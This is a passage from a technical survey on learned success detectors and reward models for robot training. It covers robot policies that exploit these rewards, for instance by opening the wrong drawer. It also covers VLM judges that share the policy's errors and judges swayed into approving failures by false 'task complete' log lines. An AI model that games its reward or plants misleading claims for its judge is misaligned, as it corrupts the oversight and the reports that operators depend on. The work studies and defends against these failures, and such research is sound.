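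### What to do if the check flags the reward

Training more gently delays the problem but doesn't remove it. In the runs with the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points a quarter of the way through training, 2.0 points halfway through, 2.7 points after three quarters and 3.8 points by the end. Success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points at the same stages, so stopping early would mostly have given up the improvement.

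Two other simple remedies failed. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the correct instruction ranked wrong-object failures above successes. Withholding the reward whenever another drawer moved more than a millimeter was too strict, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes also nudged another drawer. Training with that rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512 episodes.

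#### Putting the other objects back

The remedy that worked removes the visual evidence that leads Robometer to give wrong-object failures high scores. After each simulated episode, the software re-renders the eight frames Robometer uses, with every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position. Robometer then scores the new frames. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, that drawer appears in its original position, so the video shows no progress.

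On the starting policy's drawer episodes, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The wrong-object mean was now below the overall mean of 0.27, so the reward passed the check. Training then raised success by 14.1 points, about as much as training on true completion did, without a measurable increase in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the largest increase in such failures, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent.

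Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the images without moving any objects back. Wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so moving the objects made the difference. On the real robot, policies trained with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials, compared with 24.2 percent for policies trained with the original Robometer reward. Their success rates were about the same.

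The method requires a simulator that can restore an earlier state and move objects individually. A fleet that trains on real recordings can't use it directly, but a policy trained this way in simulation can keep the benefit on a real robot.

#### Training a small verifier

A fleet without a simulator could try another of Luo and colleagues' remedies, a small classifier trained on outcome labels. For the drawer task, they used 384 labeled episodes, some from policies that had already trained against learned rewards. The classifier gave the second policy's wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.05, below the overall mean of 0.12. In six training runs with the classifier as the only reward, success rose by an average of 15.8 points, with no measurable increase in wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave no further benefit.

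The simulator supplied those labels, but people could label a few hundred real episodes instead. The classifier works for only one task, so a fleet operator would need new labels for each task they want to protect.

### When the reward is too weak to learn from

A policy can fail to improve without exploiting its reward. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compares a trained policy's success as scored by the reward model with its true success. If the scored success is high but the true success is low, the policy is reward hacking. If both are low, the reward was probably too flat or noisy to learn from.

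The SOLE-R1 paper trained policies on 40 tasks, starting from random movements and using only a model's estimate of progress as the reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the estimates, most failures were reward hacking. The paper's own model, SOLE-R1, writes a short description of what has changed in the video before estimating progress. Policies trained on its estimates more often failed because the reward signal was weak.

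A review of 100 episodes showed a similar difference. GPT-5's most common error was reporting a success that had not happened, which made up 42 percent of its errors and 9 percent of SOLE-R1's. Missed brief contacts or changes of state made up 34 percent of SOLE-R1's errors and 14 percent of GPT-5's. Policies reached at least 50 percent success on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 and on 7 with GPT-5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, so current general models may do better.

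The training data affected which kind of failure occurred. Reward hacking increased substantially when Schroeder and colleagues trained SOLE-R1's progress estimates only on expert videos and partly reversed copies of them. The full training set also included simulated robots making random mistakes, which more closely resemble the behavior of a policy that is still learning. Luo and colleagues similarly recommend training reward models on videos in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object.

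Operators need to know whether their detector is accepting failures or rejecting successes, because fixing one problem can make the other worse. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false acceptances but also rejects more successes, and a weak policy may then receive almost no reward. Zhai and colleagues found that if their robot went too long without a success, the policy deteriorated quickly and was almost impossible to recover. To tell the problems apart, an operator can have people label some episodes from the trained policy and compare the true success rate with the detector's.

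### Learned rewards that worked

A policy trained with a learned success detector doesn't always exploit it. Training with VLAC, Zhai and colleagues' learned critic, raised success on four real tasks from about 30 to about 90 percent. Without extra human help during training, the final policies succeeded in 9 of 10 trials at sweeping a desk, 8 at moving a bowl, 8 at unfolding a mat and 10 at scooping rice. Even if VLAC would have accepted every failed trial, those errors would account for at most two of the ten trials on any task.

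Zhai and colleagues did not report what kinds of failure remained, and they did not train a policy on true outcomes for comparison, so some exploitation may have gone unnoticed. The conditions were also favorable, because the policy had already learned from demonstrations and tasks such as unfolding a mat offer fewer plausible wrong objects than a cabinet of similar drawers. VLAC's training may have helped too, because about 5 percent of its image pairs were paired with a different task's description and a progress target of zero.

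RoboReward-8B has also worked as a reward on a real robot. Lee and colleagues used it to train a policy on two tasks and compared the results with those from rewards given by a person, using 20 trials for each.

| Reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

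The same model increased wrong-object failures in Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment. The difference may be because Lee and colleagues told the robot only to pull the drawer out, so it didn't have to choose between drawers.

In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of policies trained with it. This is compatible with the drawer results, where success and wrong-object failures both rose. Overall accuracy helps predict whether training will improve the success rate, but an operator also needs the scores for each failure type to predict which failures will become more common.

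## When the labeler and the robot policy make the same mistakes

A success detector can label failures as successes even before training has pushed the policy toward those failures. If the policy and the detector both mistake one object for another, the robot takes the wrong object, the detector labels the episode a success, and the episode enters the training data as a good example. The two models agree because they share an error, so their agreement does not confirm that the robot succeeded.

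### Why it matters where the errors fall

Suppose a robot has to take a cup from a shelf that also holds a mug. In 100 of 1,000 scenes, the policy confuses the two and takes the mug. The success detector also confuses them in 100 scenes, where it accepts a mug and rejects a cup.

| | Confusions in unrelated scenes | Confusions in the same scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Mug taken and approved | 10 | 100 |
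| Cup taken and rejected | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong labels in total | 100 | 100 |
| Episodes labeled "success" | 820 | 1,000 |
| Mugs among accepted episodes | 1.2% | 10% |

If the policy and the success detector are each wrong in 10 percent of scenes, the number of failures labeled as successes depends on how often their errors coincide. If the errors are independent, the detector approves a failed attempt in 1 percent of scenes. If they occur in the same scenes, it does so in 10 percent, so filtering removes none of the failures and the fleet reports a success rate of 100 percent when the true rate is 90 percent.

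Real models will usually fall somewhere in between. If each model errs in a share *e* of scenes and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of scenes with an approved mistake is

*e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*).

With *e* = 0.1, a correlation of only 0.3 raises that share from 1 to 3.7 percent.

A published score won't reveal the problem, because it was measured on other robots' failures. The detector in the right-hand column might have a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on another policy's episodes but would score 0.50 on this fleet's, where it accepts every success and every failure.

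### Shared backbones

In RECAP, the policy starts from the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google VLM. Amin and colleagues also initialized the value function's smaller, 670-million-parameter backbone from Gemma 3.

Learning While Deploying also uses related models for its policy, critic and value function. The policy's VLM combines a Gemma language model with a SigLIP image encoder, and the critic and value function share a backbone made from a small Gemma 3 model and another SigLIP encoder. During online training, Wang and colleagues freeze the policy's backbone and update only the part that generates actions, but they keep training the critic's backbone. The critic could learn to tell apart two objects that the policy confuses, but only if the outcome labels differ between them.

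A shared backbone could cause the models to make the same errors, but they differ in size and training targets, and neither paper tested whether their mistakes coincide. In RECAP, people supply the outcome labels, so a shared confusion could distort the credit given to actions within an episode but could not cause an episode with the wrong object to be labeled a success. Shared confusion is a more direct risk when a VLM decides the outcome.

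Models can also make the same mistake without sharing a backbone. The policy that opened the wrong drawer in the *CriticHack* experiments was a small model trained for a single task, yet Robometer approved many of its mistakes. Similar training data, a poor camera angle or objects that look alike could all cause shared mistakes.

### Measurements of shared error

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs tend to approve their own errors, using medical images instead of robot videos. Six VLMs answered questions about the images, then each judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had produced them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was the judge's own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts half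 of other models' errors would accept about 70 to 90 percent of its own.

Even when a model answered the question again without seeing the original answer, its new answer matched the old error or was compatible with it in 79 percent of cases.

These figures probably overstate the risk for a robot fleet. The same model gave the answers and judged them, whereas a policy and a detector that start from the same backbone have usually been trained differently since. Jin and colleagues also found that VLMs accepted wrong answers much more often on medical images than on general ones.

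Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, included models that are related but not identical. They studied 37 language models on nine sets of text problems and measured how much a checker improves the answers it lets through:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

In the cup example, the gain is 8.8 points when the confusions are unrelated and zero when they coincide. Among recent reasoning models, the gain was largest when the checker came from a different model family, smaller when it came from the same family, and close to zero when a model checked itself. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

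For robots, the closest evidence compares policies with one another. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) ran three policies with different designs in 1,000 simulated scenes where clutter surrounded the target object. All three succeeded in 38 scenes, compared with 5.5 expected if their successes were independent. Some of this overlap must come from scenes that are easy for any robot, but all three policies had also trained on the same dataset, DROID. In a sample of 396 DROID episodes, only 69 had four or more objects close to the target. Guru and colleagues suspect that this training data explains the shared failures more than the policies' designs do.

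Four VLMs also classified the outcomes of 200 episodes from each policy as success or one of four kinds of failure. The best averaged 52 percent. The policies often went for the wrong object in clutter, and the VLMs often misread what had happened, but the paper doesn't report whether both went wrong in the same scenes.

None of these studies compares a robot policy's errors with those of a detector built on the same backbone. A fleet operator could adapt the medical test by having several detectors judge human-labeled failures from several policies. For example, a detector might accept 60 percent of wrong-object episodes as successes when they come from the policy that shares its backbone, but only 20 percent of similar episodes from other policies. If detectors built on other backbones show no such gap, the shared backbone is a likely cause.

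### Do detectors fail on the same episodes?

FailBench also measures how much detectors' errors overlap. For each pair of detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of episodes both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong, so identical errors give 1 and completely separate errors give 0. The mean over 78 pairs was 0.28.

The measured overlap between the errors of the two detectors, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, was 0.27. Some overlap would occur by chance, because each detector got about a quarter of the episodes wrong, but unrelated errors would give an overlap of only about 0.14.

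The highest overlap in errors, 0.82, was between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, which label nearly everything a failure and so get the same successes wrong. A shared bias like this seems to affect overlap more than a shared backbone does. ViFailback-8B and RoboReward-8B both come from Qwen3-VL-8B, but their overlaps with the reasoning version of that model were only 0.16 and 0.19, so further training can evidently change a model's errors a great deal.

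All eleven detectors other than RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B got the same 59 episodes wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such episodes would be less than one. Some of the 59 may have wrong reference labels, since the team didn't check them all. The rest are failures or successes that none of the eleven could recognize, so adding more detectors of the same kind wouldn't help.

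A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78 and cost about three times as much as the best single detector, which scored 0.76. If the detectors' errors had been independent, the vote would have scored about 0.82. On contact-rich assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

These comparisons are all between detectors. A detector that rarely errs on the same episodes as other detectors may still label a fleet policy's mistakes as successes.

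### When the robot's log reaches the judge

A policy's mistake can also reach the detector as text. If the robot's software writes "cup grasped" when the gripper closes, and the detector receives that line along with the video, its judgment is no longer independent of the policy, whatever backbone the detector uses.

Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, tested how much a false log line affects a VLM's judgment. They gave three VLMs up to 12 frames from short stretches of robot video and asked whether the robot was moving toward its goal or away from it. To exclude lucky guesses, they counted only stretches that the VLM judged correctly both forward and in reverse. They then added a false log line to videos in which the robot was moving away from its goal.

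A line reporting progress reversed correct judgments more often than a neutral line did, by 10 percentage points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 19 for Qwen3.7 Flash and 35 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

In a harder test, another model wrote eight claims that the task was complete, and the team selected the first one that changed the judgment. When queried again with the selected claim, Qwen reversed 37 of 73 correct judgments, compared with 7 of 73 for unrelated log lines selected the same way. In one case, the video showed that a robot never passed a pen to its other arm, but Qwen's explanation was that "the execution log confirms the successful completion of the task". The selected claims had no detectable effect on Gemini.

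A warning that the log might be wrong cut GPT-6.1 Sol's reversals from 32 of 91 to 1. With Gemini, the warning also removed the benefit of accurate logs. Leaving the log out is safer for a fleet when the detector's job is to judge what the video shows.

The logs in this study were artificial, and Zhao and Yang did not measure the effect on training. Among the robot judges they cite, only one receives text other than the instruction, and that text describes the simulator's state, so the problem may be uncommon today. It could become more common if policies that describe their own actions are trained against judges that read those descriptions, because training would reward whatever wording the judge accepts.

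### Objects that neither driving model detects

Self-driving companies use large models offline to label recordings for the smaller models that run in the car. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes transferring the abilities of large "teacher" models to smaller "student" models. The driving model, the simulator and the Critic, which looks for bad driving, all come from one foundation model. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that auto-labelers categorize selected recordings before retraining, and presents the Critic as protection against the driving model "grading its own homework".

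Neither article reports how often the Critic and the driving model make the same error. The company has other sources of evidence, though, including rider reports, lidar and radar alongside the cameras, and a separate onboard system that checks planned movements against physical limits and traffic laws.

An offline labeler's one real advantage over the model in the car is access to the whole recording. If a parked van hides a cyclist for two seconds, the labeler can use later frames to work out where the cyclist was. But if the cyclist never comes into view, or the labeler misses the cyclist throughout, the cyclist gets no label. Training usually treats unlabeled space as background, so if the onboard model detects the cyclist, training penalizes the correct detection. If both models miss the cyclist, comparing their outputs shows no disagreement.

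Reviewing a sample of labels can reveal robot episodes that the labeler wrongly approved, but it won't reveal objects the labeler missed, because those objects have no labels. To find them, someone has to search the original recordings or look from another position.

Zhu, Wang and Feng (2026) took the second approach in *Drones as Annotators*. They point out that a fully blocked object "leaves no evidence for annotation" and that cameras mounted beside the lidar share its viewpoint. They hovered a drone 400 feet above an intersection and combined its view of the vehicles with lidar from a car on the ground. The resulting labels were better than those from existing auto-labelers that relied on the car's sensors.

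However, the human annotators who made the reference labels also used the drone's detections to find vehicles, so a vehicle that the drone missed could be absent from both sets of labels. The team separately checked the labels against an instrumented vehicle of known position and size. This tests the labels' accuracy, but one vehicle can't show how many others are missing. A drone is also practical only at selected sites. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) uses fixed roadside sensors for the other viewpoint, which limits it to places that have them.

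*AevaScenes* (Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues, 2026) relied on human annotators instead. The offline models were too unreliable beyond 200 meters, where an object may return only about 13 laser points, so annotators labeled the recordings from scratch. A detector then flagged disagreements with their labels for correction, and people reviewed every frame again. Labeling without the model's suggestions kept the model's omissions out of the initial labels, but it is expensive for a dataset with over 8 million boxes.

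### Sources of independent evidence

A second check is useful to the extent that it catches the first one's mistakes, which its overall accuracy doesn't measure. In the fleet whose detector approved all 100 mugs, a VLM from another family might be right in 95 percent of the 1,000 scenes, but if all 50 of its errors are on mugs that look like cups, 50 mugs would still be approved. A scale might catch 80 of the 100 mugs and wrongly reject 45 of the 900 cups. Its overall accuracy would be slightly lower, at 93.5 percent, but only 20 mugs would still be approved.

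| Evidence | Main costs | Common errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Another model family | Another query for each episode | Hidden contact, ambiguous instructions, gaps in similar training data |
| Another camera | Hardware, calibration, more video to process | Details hidden from both cameras, or a model that misreads both views |
| Force or weight sensor | Hardware, calibration, expected values for each object | Wrong objects of similar weight, or the right object in the wrong place |
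| State of the finished product | A test for each product, and a delay | Damage or spills that the test doesn't cover |
| People | Paid time for each episode | Details the video doesn't show, or deference to a label they have already seen |

A VLM from another model family is the easiest check to add because it needs no new hardware, and results from language models suggest that it works better than querying the same model twice. But both models rely on the same images, so a force sensor or a connection test should help more than another VLM when a plug stops just short of its socket.

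Extra cameras help only if the software uses them properly, as the grapes episode in FailBench showed. Judging each view separately and flagging disagreements might work better than giving one model all the views, but FailBench didn't test this.

Testing the finished product comes closest to measuring what the fleet's owner wants. A packing fleet could weigh each sealed box, and a robot that plugs in network cables could check for a signal. The result doesn't depend on how the attempt looked, but it doesn't show which action caused a failure. Many household tasks also have no simple test of this kind.

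The same model can also provide some new evidence if it gets a narrower question or different information. *VeriHarness* (2026) makes this argument for software agents, whose checker can look up a source that the original attempt left out or repeat a calculation. Jin and colleagues had a VLM identify the visual detail that would distinguish two possible answers, then examine that detail without seeing either answer. For a robot, the question might be whether the object in the gripper has a handle. An early version of their test withdrew 24 percent of wrong approvals and 12 percent of correct ones. At those rates, the cup fleet would lose about 109 good episodes to remove 24 mugs, so this version would suit a weak policy better than one that succeeds 90 percent of the time.

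People are the most flexible source, but their time is limited, so fleet operators will probably send them only the episodes on which the automated checks disagree. That would miss shared errors, which occur where the checks agree. Reviewers therefore also need some episodes that every check accepted, and they should judge each episode before seeing its automated label.

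## Keeping a success detector accurate as the policy improves

Checking a detector against human labels shows how accurate it is on the current policy's episodes. The next policy will probably succeed more often and fail in different ways, so the measured accuracy may soon be out of date.

### What can change between rounds

A detector is calibrated if its scores match the true success rate. For example, 80 percent of the episodes it scores at 0.8 should be successes. Calibration drift is a mismatch that develops over several retraining rounds. An operator needs a different measurement to detect each of its three possible causes.

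As the policy's success rate rises, the same detector score corresponds to a higher chance of success. Suppose a detector is calibrated when half of all attempts succeed, so a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the attempt succeeded. If the success rate rises to 90 percent, and successes and failures each look the same as before, those odds become 36 to 1, or a 97 percent chance. The detector still accepts the same share of failures, as in the earlier comparison of a weak and a strong policy. A rise in the success rate on human-labeled episodes shows that this shift has happened.

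Training the policy can also change which types of failure remain. If it mostly eliminates failures that are easy to recognize, the detector will mistake a larger share of failures for successes, even though the detector itself hasn't changed. To notice this, an operator has to record the share of failures that the detector accepts and count failures by type.

Finally, someone may retrain the detector. Running the old and new versions on the same saved episodes shows the effect of retraining alone.

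### Fewer failures, but harder ones to detect

*When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a fixed detector as the policy improved. In the paper's simulator, a robot arm tries to put a 4-centimeter cube in a tray whose rim is 2 centimeters above its floor. An attempt succeeds if the cube lies still on the tray floor and the gripper has let go. The detector, a VLM called Qwen3.8-27B, sees one image of the final state from a low camera in front of the tray.

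The policy is a scripted controller with a few adjustable settings, such as the height at which it releases the cube. In each round, the robot makes 100 attempts with randomly drawn settings, and the software fits a new distribution of settings to selected attempts. In the main experiment, it selected only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes, so the detector's mistakes could not affect training. For comparison, the team also ran the controller without training and with the distribution refitted to all 100 attempts. Each condition had 20 runs with different random seeds and 500 attempts per run.

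The failure of interest is a hover, in which the gripper is still holding the cube above the tray floor when the attempt ends.

| | No training | Refitted to all attempts | Trained on true successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.8% | 66.7% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| Accepted hovers, as a share of hovers | 31.1% | 41.4% | 50.0% |
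| Hovers below the rim, as a share of hovers | 31.3% | 45.7% | 52.6% |

Training made the whole system better, because undetected hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 percent of attempts. It also made the detector a worse monitor of what still went wrong. The share of hovers it accepted rose by 18.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 9.7 to 28.1). Both are possible because

false acceptances per attempt = failures per attempt × false acceptances per failure,

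and hovers became rarer much faster than the detector's miss rate rose.

The higher miss rate affects failure counts made with the detector. In the trained runs, the detector detected 89 of 175 hovers. An operator who corrected that count with the 31 percent miss rate measured without training would estimate 129 hovers, about a quarter too few.

#### Why the rim matters

When the gripper holds the cube below the tray's rim, the front wall can hide the gap under the cube, and the image looks much like a success. The gap is visible when the cube is above the rim. Guan and colleagues tested this with staged hovers in 40 scenes. The detector accepted 148 of the 160 hovers below the rim and none of the 160 above it.

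The number of hovers the detector accepted depended heavily on camera position. With the camera directly above, it accepted none of the 160 low hovers. With a level side camera it accepted 16, and with an oblique camera it accepted all 160, along with 85 of the high hovers.

In the main experiment, the detector's acceptance rate at each height changed little. It accepted 86 percent of hovers below the rim without training and 90 percent after training. For hovers above the rim, the rate was 6 percent without training and 5 percent after. Even if these rates had not changed at all, the larger share of low hovers would have raised the overall miss rate from 31 to 48 percent, which is almost the whole increase.

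#### How much of the rise came from refitting

Refitting the settings to all attempts left the success rate unchanged but raised the detector's miss rate by 10.3 points, more than half of the total increase. The starting heights were spread evenly between 4 and 50 millimeters, whereas the fitted distribution has more low heights. Selecting true successes added 8.6 points (interval 1.4 to 15.8). The selection may also have increased the share of hovers below the rim beyond the effect of refitting, but this is uncertain because the interval for that difference runs from −0.7 to 14.6 points.

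The controller's design may explain why low hovers survived. It uses the same height setting whether or not it lets go of the cube, and the software always leaves at least a 2 percent chance that it won't let go. As training lowers the release height, the remaining failures to release also happen lower down. Guan and colleagues consider this explanation plausible but have not isolated the design's effect, and a neural policy might not link successes and failures in the same way. They established the main result for only one detector, task and camera, using a protocol they revised after seeing earlier runs, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real fleets. But training could leave hard-to-see failures in many other tasks, such as plugs that stop just short of their sockets.

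### When the detector selects the training data

In companion experiments, Guan and colleagues did let the detector choose which attempts to train on. They tested two detectors on two tasks with two cameras, with five runs of each of the eight combinations. For comparison, they shuffled the detector's labels in every round, separately among the true successes and the true failures. This kept the number of each kind of error the same but randomized which attempts were mislabeled. The table shows how often the final policies failed in the ways the team had chosen to track for each combination.

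| Detector, task and camera | Detector's labels | Shuffled labels | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, stacking, low front | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.2 (0.0 to 0.6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stacking, oblique | 5.6% | 2.0% | 3.6 (1.6 to 5.6) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, low front | 3.2% | 3.0% | 0.2 (−3.2 to 3.2) |
| Qwen3.8-27B, tray, oblique | 16.0% | 10.0% | 6.0 (4.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, stacking, low front | 4.2% | 2.6% | 1.6 (−1.4 to 5.4) |
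| Qwen3-VL-8B, stacking, oblique | 5.6% | 2.4% | 3.2 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, low front | 15.4% | 1.2% | 14.2 (6.0 to 21.4) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, tray, oblique | 3.4% | 2.8% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |

Systematic errors clearly did more harm than random ones in four of the eight combinations. The results for the other four, including the tray and low front camera from the main experiment, are inconclusive. With only five runs each, they don't rule out that systematic errors did more harm there too.

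In the combination with the largest difference, the tracked failure was a cube lying on the table behind the tray. Qwen3-VL-8B could not distinguish this from a success when the scene was viewed from the front. In an earlier test, it had classified all 51 successes and all 17 failures of this kind as successes. Training on its labels gave a success rate of 75.8 percent, compared with 92.8 percent for training on the shuffled labels.

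Training on the detector's labels usually helped, even though the labels were flawed. In an earlier set of runs, the team compared it with training on true outcomes in seven combinations with a known weakness. Training on the detector's labels reduced the tracked failures in six of them, but usually by less than training on true outcomes did.

### Keeping the detector and changing its threshold

The simplest response is to keep the detector fixed. *GroundedDream* (2026) trains one success classifier for each real-robot task, then freezes it and uses it for every policy under comparison. This rules out classifier changes as a cause of differences between the policies' scores, but coverage shift can still cause them. Guan and colleagues use that term for a change in the set of failures that reach a fixed detector.

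A frozen detector may do much worse if training optimizes its score directly. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), an image generation model learned from its own judgments of its pictures. As training continued, the rank correlation between a frozen verifier's scores and an outside panel's fell from 0.76 to 0.18.

Moving the threshold takes little effort and can correct for a change in the success rate. It can also remove false acceptances if the detector gives failures somewhat lower scores than successes. In three of Guan and colleagues' combinations, a stricter threshold during training raised the final success rate by about 11 percentage points. In another combination, the threshold needed to exclude the tracked failures also excluded about two thirds of the successes in the team's test images, and the final success rate fell from 91.4 to 72.8 percent.

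Having the detector confirm each acceptance from a second camera was more dependable, with final success rates of 93.8 to 97.4 percent in all eight combinations, compared with 97.0 percent for training on true outcomes. This requires another query per accepted episode, but the second view provides evidence that is missing from the first image, which adjusting the threshold cannot do.

### Retraining the detector on its own labels

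Operators can also retrain the detector on new episodes. If the detector labels those episodes itself, retraining needs no human labeling, but it adds no outside information about which labels are wrong.

*Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a refresh. Their system, SealedLoop, trained a simulated robot to put groceries in a basket. In most runs, a classifier selected the successful episodes for training, and the software retrained the classifier on its own labels. The team later replayed 114 rounds with the original, frozen classifier. The statistical test used to decide on the new policy, which relied on the classifier's labels, gave a different result in only 7 rounds, and no run would have kept a different policy.

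In 98 of the 114 rounds, the refreshed and frozen classifiers disagreed on at most one of the 300 episodes collected for training, so the refresh had little effect in most rounds. However, the replay used recorded episodes and did not retrain any policy on the frozen classifier's labels.

In a few of the rounds, retraining made the classifier much worse. One batch of new episodes contained no failures, and the classifier retrained on it accepted all 36 failures in the next policy's test episodes as successes, while the frozen classifier accepted none. An operator can prevent this by including old failures in every training batch.

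Freezing the classifier wouldn't have prevented every error. In another round, the refreshed classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures in which the final image resembled a success. In the two the paper shows, the gripper is still holding a can at the near edge of the basket. The frozen classifier scored those two failures 0.96 and 0.95, so the policy's behavior exposed a weakness that the classifier had from the start.

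Driving simulations by Huang and colleagues support using true labels. They refreshed a learned critic on its own preferences in three runs and on true driving scores in three others. The critic refreshed on its own preferences approved one new policy per run, and all three drove worse than their predecessors in a city outside the training data. The critic refreshed on true scores approved none, which was correct, because none of the new policies was better in that city.

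Repeating the refresh doesn't seem to help either. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* retrained its verifier on the verifier's own labels between rounds. The verifier's agreement with the outside panel recovered to 0.50 after the first refresh but only to 0.19 after the fourth, and it declined again within every round.

### Retraining the detector on human labels

Human labels can correct the detector because they include its mistakes. In *EvoHIL*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that learns from the confirmations operators give when a robot finishes a task. It has several safeguards:

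- Only a human confirmation can make an image a positive example. If the classifier reports a success that nobody confirms, the image becomes a provisional negative.
- The software tests each new version on a quarter of the labeled data that it keeps out of training, and rejects it if its balanced accuracy is 0.92 or lower.
- After a new version passes, the classifier in use moves only a tenth of the way toward it.

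The researchers changed the scene twice during training on each of two tasks. By the end, the refreshed classifier agreed with the human confirmations about 96 percent of the time on one task and 91 percent on the other, while the original classifier's agreement had dropped to about 46 and 40 percent.

These figures come from one run per task and measure adaptation to new scenes, not to an improved policy's failures. They also measure agreement with the confirmations, which can be wrong. If an operator forgets to confirm a success, or the classifier detects it before the operator confirms it, the image counts as a failure in both training and testing. A fleet could avoid this bias by having people label a sample of episodes as successes or failures, instead of treating a missing confirmation as a failure.

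Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, tested updating a reward model as the policy changed. The model learns from outcome labels to predict the chance that an episode will succeed. They trained it on 50 episodes from the starting policy and used it to improve that policy. They then updated it with 50 episodes from the improved policy and trained the policy again. On two real tasks, this gave success rates 8 to 12 percentage points higher than training the reward model once on all 100 episodes.

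With 50 test trials per task, that is a difference of only four to six successes. The reward model in the comparison had already learned from the improved policy's episodes, so it wasn't out of date. The result suggests that updating in stages helps, but doesn't show how much a fleet loses by keeping an old detector. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites comparisons on peg insertion and cup stacking that also favor refreshing, though each used a single seed and total costs were unequal.

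#### Where to start each retraining

In each round of RECAP, Amin and colleagues retrain both the value function and the policy from the pretrained checkpoint, rather than from their latest versions, using all the data collected for the task so far. They found that this helps avoid drift over several rounds. They say continuing from the latest versions might also work, but they report no comparison.

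The same practice would suit a success detector. If a bad batch of labels damages one version, the operator can correct or remove the batch and retrain from the checkpoint, without carrying over the damaged weights. But restarting doesn't remove wrong labels from the data. Training on all past episodes can also give old, easy failures too much influence, so recent failures may need extra weight.

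### Test cases near the boundary of success

Guan and colleagues recommend keeping test cases close to the physical boundary between success and failure. For the tray and low front camera, their first test included hovers only above the rim. The detector accepted no failures, so the team classified that combination as having no blind spot. But when the policy later trained on the detector's labels, hovers made up 81 percent of the failures the detector accepted.

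A fleet operator can stage such cases on a real robot. The set might include cups whose bases extend one, two and three centimeters over the edge of a shelf, or plugs inserted to several depths. The operator should record each case with the cameras the fleet uses, keep the recordings out of training, and test every new detector version on them before it replaces the old one. A frozen detector will give the same scores on the same recordings, so the operator needs new recordings to check whether a moved camera or different lighting has affected it.

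An operator can't predict everything a policy will do from test cases. Guan and colleagues used the detector's acceptance rate for each failure type in the first test to forecast the final failures for Qwen3.8-27B with the tray and oblique camera. They forecast that edge and hover failures would fall to 0.3 percent of attempts, but the actual figure was 16.0 percent. Acceptance rates within a type had changed as the policy reached new positions. An operator therefore still needs human labels from the current policy's episodes.

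### A record for each round

In this hypothetical record, people label 1,000 attempts in each of three rounds. Obvious failures are those a person can recognize at a glance. The operator retrains the detector with human-labeled near misses before round 3.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector version | A | A | B |
| True success rate | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Failures audited | 400 | 100 | 100 |
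| Obvious failures accepted | 18 of 360 | 3 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Near misses accepted | 24 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| False acceptances per attempt | 4.2% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| False acceptances per failure | 10.5% | 27% | 11% |
| Successes rejected | 60 of 600 | 90 of 900 | 135 of 900 |

In both rounds 1 and 2, the detector accepts 5 percent of obvious failures and 60 percent of near misses. The share of all failures it accepts rises in round 2 because near misses now make up 40 percent of failures instead of 10 percent. In round 3 the mix of failures stays the same, but the retrained detector, version B, accepts fewer near misses and rejects more successes. Running both versions on the saved test cases would confirm that the retraining caused the difference.

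The record should include the number of audited failures, because that number falls as the policy improves. In Guan and colleagues' trained runs, 500 attempts contained only 4 to 15 hovers. At a 97 percent success rate, 1,000 randomly chosen attempts would contain about 30 failures. If the detector accepted 8 of them, or 27 percent, its true miss rate could plausibly be from 14 to 44 percent. A change from 11 to 27 percent would be hard to distinguish from chance, so the operator would need to choose the audit sample in a way that finds more failures.

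## Auditing labels with a small human sample

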